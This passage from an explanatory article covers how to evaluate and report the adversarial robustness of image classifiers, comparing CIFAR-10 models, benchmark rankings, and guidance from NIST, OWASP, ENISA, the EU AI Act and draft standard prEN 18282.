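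Mousavi and colleagues trained a small network on the measured results of 2,000 student models to predict accuracy and robustness. To choose a student for a particular device, they run an evolutionary search for the best predicted accuracy and robustness within a limit on operations.

According to the ProARD paper, ProARD needs a sixtieth of the GPU hours that RSLAD needs to supply 50 devices. That would mean all of ProARD's training takes less computing than a single RSLAD run, which is surprising for a method that trains for 660 epochs. The comparison may include training a new teacher for every device, which a sensible designer would avoid. ProARD still looks attractive for a company with many kinds of device, but for one device, ordinary distillation is simpler and gives almost the same accuracy on MobileNetV3.

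### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A designer can also run an accurate network and a robust one on the same image and mix their output probabilities:

p = (1 − λ) · p_accurate + λ · p_robust.

Suppose an attacker makes the accurate network give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network gives the correct class a probability more than (1 − λ)/λ higher than that wrong class. With λ = 0.8, a lead of more than 0.25 is enough. On an unaltered image, a confident accurate network can correct the robust network's mistake if the wrong class leads by less than 0.25 in the robust network. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores to increase this difference in confidence, without retraining either network.

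The table compares a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images with two mixtures from RobustBench. Both mixtures combine a robust network of the same architecture, trained with the same number of synthetic images, and a ResNet-152 added for accuracy. One of them, Adaptive Smoothing, also has a third network that adjusts the mix for each image.

| Model | Clean | Best known robust accuracy |
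|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

MixedNUTS gains 1.94 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.98 under attack, so it makes fewer errors than the robust network alone unless attackers alter more than about 66% of inputs. For Adaptive Smoothing, that threshold is 43%. MixedNUTS also makes fewer errors than the larger WideResNet-94-16 if attackers alter less than about 27% of inputs. It is more accurate on clean images than the undefended WideResNet-28-10, so it makes fewer errors than that model at any attack rate. It makes fewer errors than the 99.5% model once attackers alter more than 5.8% of inputs, while the WideResNet-94-16 does so above 7.3%.

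However, the system has to keep both networks in memory and run both on every image. Running them in parallel can limit the delay, but not the total computing. Skipping the robust network on images that look harmless would save computing, but an attacker could then try to make altered images look harmless.

Choosing the network by an image's source is safer, if attackers can't fake the source. Suppose attackers alter 5% of all images, but every altered image arrives through a public upload page that supplies 20% of the traffic. The attack rate is then 25% on uploads and zero elsewhere. If all errors are equally harmful, the 99.5% model would be better for the traffic as a whole, since 5% is below the WideResNet-94-16's threshold of 7.3%. Using the robust network for uploads and the accurate one for everything else gives fewer errors than either network alone, and each image needs only one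 pass.

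## Reporting a robustness evaluation so that others can choose from it

A break-even attack rate is easy to work out, but only if a model's developers have published the right figures. Many publish just clean accuracy and accuracy under one attack at one budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out what else an evaluation needs, starting from the principle that a claim of robustness must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. "This model resists attack" fails that test because it is either impossible to check or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap the image for a different one. One good attack could, however, refute the claim that "this model classifies 70% of these images correctly whatever an attacker does within 8/255".

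### What to report

| Item | What to state | Wrong choice it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | attacker's goal, knowledge, allowed changes and budget | protection against an attack nobody will make |
| Clean accuracy | accuracy on all unaltered test inputs, and the share the model refuses to classify | a robust model with too many everyday errors |
| Undefended baseline | clean accuracy of the same architecture with the same data and training effort | underestimating the accuracy lost |
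| Robust accuracy | AutoAttack and the best adaptive attack, combined image by image | a model that stops only standard attacks |
| Certified accuracy | norm, radius and chance of a wrong certificate | mistaking a failed attack for a guarantee |
| Other budgets and norms | accuracy as the budget grows, and under norms not used in training | a model that suits only one test |
| Attack effort | steps, restarts, queries, random runs and GPU hours | a model whose testers gave up early |
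| Training data | number of real, pretraining and synthetic images | crediting the architecture with the effect of data |
| Size and speed | parameters, operations and latency on named hardware | a model too slow or large to deploy |
| Chance | training runs, test images and intervals | paying for a lucky result |
| Code and weights | the exact weights tested and a script to run them | relying on a figure nobody can check |

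The 2019 guide recommends reporting most of these, but omits the clean accuracy of an undefended model, the network's size and speed, and results from repeated training runs. A designer needs those figures to decide whether to use a defence, even though a researcher doesn't need them to find out whether it works.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. They think some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not.

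### Describing the attacker

The purpose of a test determines which attacker to assume. A company protecting a spam filter may reasonably assume that attackers can't see the model. Someone testing a car's vision system may want to know the worst that could happen, even if no attacker is involved. An attack is useful there because it searches for failures directly, while random testing is bad at finding rare ones. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

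Whatever the purpose of an evaluation, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence may still depend on a secret, as encryption depends on a key, if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the model's output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got. A company can keep its preprocessing settings private, but it should test its defence as if attackers had discovered them.

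The attacker's goal also determines which errors to count. For a malware detector, the main danger is malware that passes as harmless, so the evaluation should give the detection rate under attack and the false-positive rate. If a model can refuse suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting clean accuracy against the refusal threshold. With only a single figure, a model could look robust because it refuses a large share of ordinary inputs.

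### Combining attacks, budgets and norms

Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images. The model's accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 60% if the attacks succeed on the same 40 images, but 20% if they succeed on entirely different images. An evaluation that lists 60% for each attack doesn't distinguish between these cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, which is how AutoAttack calculates its score.

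Testing at several budgets matters because the best model at one budget may be worse at another. Among Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 networks, the one with the least noise certified the most images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues want the curve of accuracy against budget to continue until accuracy reaches zero, partly to show that the attack works. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable, so high accuracy at that budget probably means the evaluation is flawed.

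Plotting accuracy against attack budget needn't take much more computing than a few ordinary tests. For each image, the tester can search for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, halving the range each time. For ℓ∞ budgets of up to 128 brightness steps, that takes about seven attacks per image instead of 128.

Results under norms not used in training belong in a separate column. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an ℓ∞ attack doesn't disprove a claim of robustness only to ℓ2 changes, but the designer still needs to know the result. The ResNet-50 and ViT-S trained by Bai and colleagues have similar accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but the ViT-S is more than twice as accurate under ℓ2 attacks.

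An average over many attack types can mislead too. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. This result depends on the strength of the strongest attacks tested, so an evaluation should report the average and also the worst case at attack strengths the designer considers realistic.

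Certified accuracy describes a particular set of test inputs and doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs. A Lipschitz network or a smoothed classifier can compute a certified radius for each new input, but the radius doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### Showing how hard the testers tried

A high robust accuracy can mean a strong model or a weak attack, so readers need to know how much effort went into the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks generally stop improving in under 100 or 1,000 steps, with a step size of one brightness level. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't find more adversarial examples. A 100-step limit is hard to justify as part of the threat model, since few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

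Query-based attacks often need many queries, sometimes over 100,000 per image. AutoAttack's Square Attack stops at 5,000, which is enough to reveal many cases of gradient masking, but a designer worried about attackers who will make more queries should ask for a longer test.

Listing many similar attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each adapted to the defence, along with the settings and how the testers chose those settings. Even such a table doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose developers had all tried adaptive attacks. Developers should therefore also explain why their defence might block a standard attack and how they tried to get around the defence, so that outside testers have somewhere to start.

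A comparison with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has measured for each one. If a paper reported 99% for its defence and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. Using the original figure would make a better new defence look worse than the old one.

### Baselines, data, speed and chance

An undefended baseline is useful only if it matches the robust model. VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary networks, pairs one of its robust WideResNet-70-16 models with a smaller WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy comes from the original 2016 WideResNet paper. The robust model has 95.51% clean accuracy and the baseline has 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained with a modern recipe would probably do better than this baseline, so the comparison may hide a loss of accuracy. Bunzel lists such substitutions as a limitation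 and recommends training ordinary versions of the missing architectures.

Labels for extra training data can be ambiguous. RobustBench has a column for extra data, but it usually lists models trained on synthetic images as having none. Its top CIFAR-10 model is listed this way, although a note beside it mentions 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test (26 of 98) used extra data. Another 22 have only a note about synthetic images, so almost half of the models trained on something beyond CIFAR-10's own images. Filtering the table for models without extra data therefore still leaves models trained on very different amounts of data.

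Computing figures need units and conditions. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion operations per image for a WideResNet-28-10, while Huang and colleagues give about 5 billion. The figures probably differ only because one team counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations and the other counts them as one. Latency depends on the hardware and on how many images the system processes together. The latency reported for the smoothed BEiT model is ambiguous because it could be the time for one image or for a whole batch.

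Developers should report the average and spread of their results over several training runs, so that others can judge whether a difference between models is due to chance. They should also publish a list of the test images that the model classified correctly under every attack. For CIFAR-10, this takes 10,000 yes-or-no entries, or about 1.3 kilobytes. If two models both have such lists, anyone can compare them with a paired test without repeating the attacks.

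Releasing code and weights lets other people find mistakes that the developers missed. Rebuilding the defences from ICLR 2018 took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the exact model they tested, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. Releasing a retrained version is less useful because the same training recipe can give different results, as Debenedetti and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce a published score.

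### Three published models

The table applies the checklist to three CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy figures and training data come from RobustBench, except the 96.0% baseline, which comes from VanillaBench. Sizes and operation counts for the two larger networks are estimates based on similar networks.

| Item | WideResNet-94-16 | Same network with MeanSparse | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | white-box, ℓ∞ 8/255 | white-box, ℓ∞ 8/255 | white-box, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
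| Clean accuracy | 93.68% | 93.60% | 92.16% |
| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% | 67.73% |
| Best known robust accuracy | 73.71% | 73.10% | 67.73% |
| 95% interval for the line above | ±0.9 points | ±0.9 points | ±0.9 points |
| Adaptive attack | not listed | Auto-PGD with BPDA | not listed |
| Undefended baseline | none published | none published | 94.78% or 96.0% |
| Synthetic training images | 300 million | 300 million | 20 million |
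| Parameters | about 365 million | about 365 million | 36 million |
| Operations per image | about 100 billion | about 100 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Certified accuracy | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Other budgets and norms | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Attack computing | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Latency | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Spread over training runs | not listed | not listed | not listed |

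"Not listed" means that the figure is missing from RobustBench's table, though the developers may have measured it. Amini and colleagues, for instance, tried their own adaptive attack on a smaller network with MeanSparse.

The table is enough for some decisions. There is no reason to add MeanSparse to the WideResNet-94-16 for this threat. The larger network has 6 points more robust accuracy than the WideResNet-28-10 but needs about ten times the operations. A designer who expects ℓ2 attacks or has a strict time limit would have to test the models again.

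Missing baselines also make it harder to choose a model. The robust WideResNet-28-10 makes fewer errors overall than RobustBench's undefended version once attackers alter more than 3.7% of inputs. With VanillaBench's baseline for the same architecture, the threshold is 5.4%. Nobody can calculate how much accuracy the WideResNet-94-16 loses to robust training until someone trains an ordinary version.

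### When one number picks the wrong winner

VanillaBench names the MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ test, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. Bunzel took this figure from RobustBench's AutoAttack column. The next column lists the model's accuracy under a stronger attack as 73.10%, slightly below the plain WideResNet-94-16's 73.71%.

Other rankings change more. The network with a neural-ODE block would rank fifth by AutoAttack score, but it ranks 16th by best known accuracy. RobustBench flags the AutoAttack results for that model and for k-winners-take-all as potentially unreliable. It doesn't flag either of the MeanSparse models, although better attacks lowered their accuracy by 2.18 and 3.14 points, so readers should compare the AutoAttack and best known accuracy columns even for models without a warning.

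The mistake hardly affects VanillaBench's main subject, clean accuracy. Ranking models by best known accuracy instead would lower the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust only from 93.65% to 93.52%. But a MeanSparse model also tops VanillaBench's other three rankings, for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Anyone choosing a model from those rankings should first look for results from attacks adapted to MeanSparse.

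### What official and professional guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences, AI 100-2, agrees well with the evidence. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best, and warns that they reduce accuracy and need more computing. It also recommends testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks, but doesn't provide a standard format for reporting results.

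ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives much less specific advice. OWASP quotes its recommendation to "choose and define a more resilient model design", from *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. This is reasonable but hard to act on without a way to measure resilience. OWASP links the advice to two very different defenses, evasion-robust models and defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs. OWASP's references on distillation include Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper *Defensive distillation is not robust to adversarial examples*.

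ENISA also recommends adding "some adversarial examples to the training dataset". Taken literally, this could mean a fixed batch made in advance, but effective adversarial training keeps making new examples as the network learns.

The international standards cover only part of the subject. According to OWASP, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029 discusses the robustness of neural networks in general but not adversarial inputs explicitly. A second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods for proving robustness, so it is better suited to reporting certified accuracy than results from attacks.

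The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, has an entry on evasion-robust models. The May 2026 copy sensibly tells developers to measure robustness before choosing a remedy, and names three testing toolkits. But it lists gradient masking as a remedy, noting only that it takes computing power and may not work against every attack. It adds that combining gradient masking with ensembles may improve robustness. It recommends k-winners-take-all (misprinted as "kTWA"), gated batch normalisation and ensembles as architectures, and warns that "highly determined" attackers can still defeat them.

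That warning is too weak for k-winners-take-all. Two public attacks, one run of Auto-PGD and Square Attack from 30 random starting points, together reduced one such network's accuracy to 7.40%. The entry cites Athalye and colleagues' paper on masked gradients, but a designer who followed the entry without reading that paper could choose a defence that researchers had already broken in 2020. OWASP's advice on limiting queries and hiding confidence scores is more useful, though it doesn't stop attackers who build their examples on another model.

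### Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft standard

In the EU, developers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring or recruitment, will have a legal duty to address evasion. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The Act doesn't specify which attack or perturbation budget to test with, or set a minimum robust accuracy. Many image classifiers and malware detectors aren't classed as high-risk, so the duty doesn't cover them.

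For most high-risk systems, the duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

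The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into practical requirements. It has a clause on preventing, detecting and responding to evasion, and others on adversarial testing, what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria and documentation. These match several items in the checklist, but the clause on adversarial testing is only about a page long, so it is unlikely to specify attacks and budgets in much detail. DIN, the German standards body, says the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Without an agreed attack and budget, two providers could meet the same criterion with results that can't be compared.

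The draft isn't yet a European standard and may still change. DIN's listing for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. A formal vote would normally follow. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let these standards skip that vote after a positive enquiry, and to leave any comments for the next version. If they use this route for prEN 18282, they could publish it before dealing with objections to its testing requirements.
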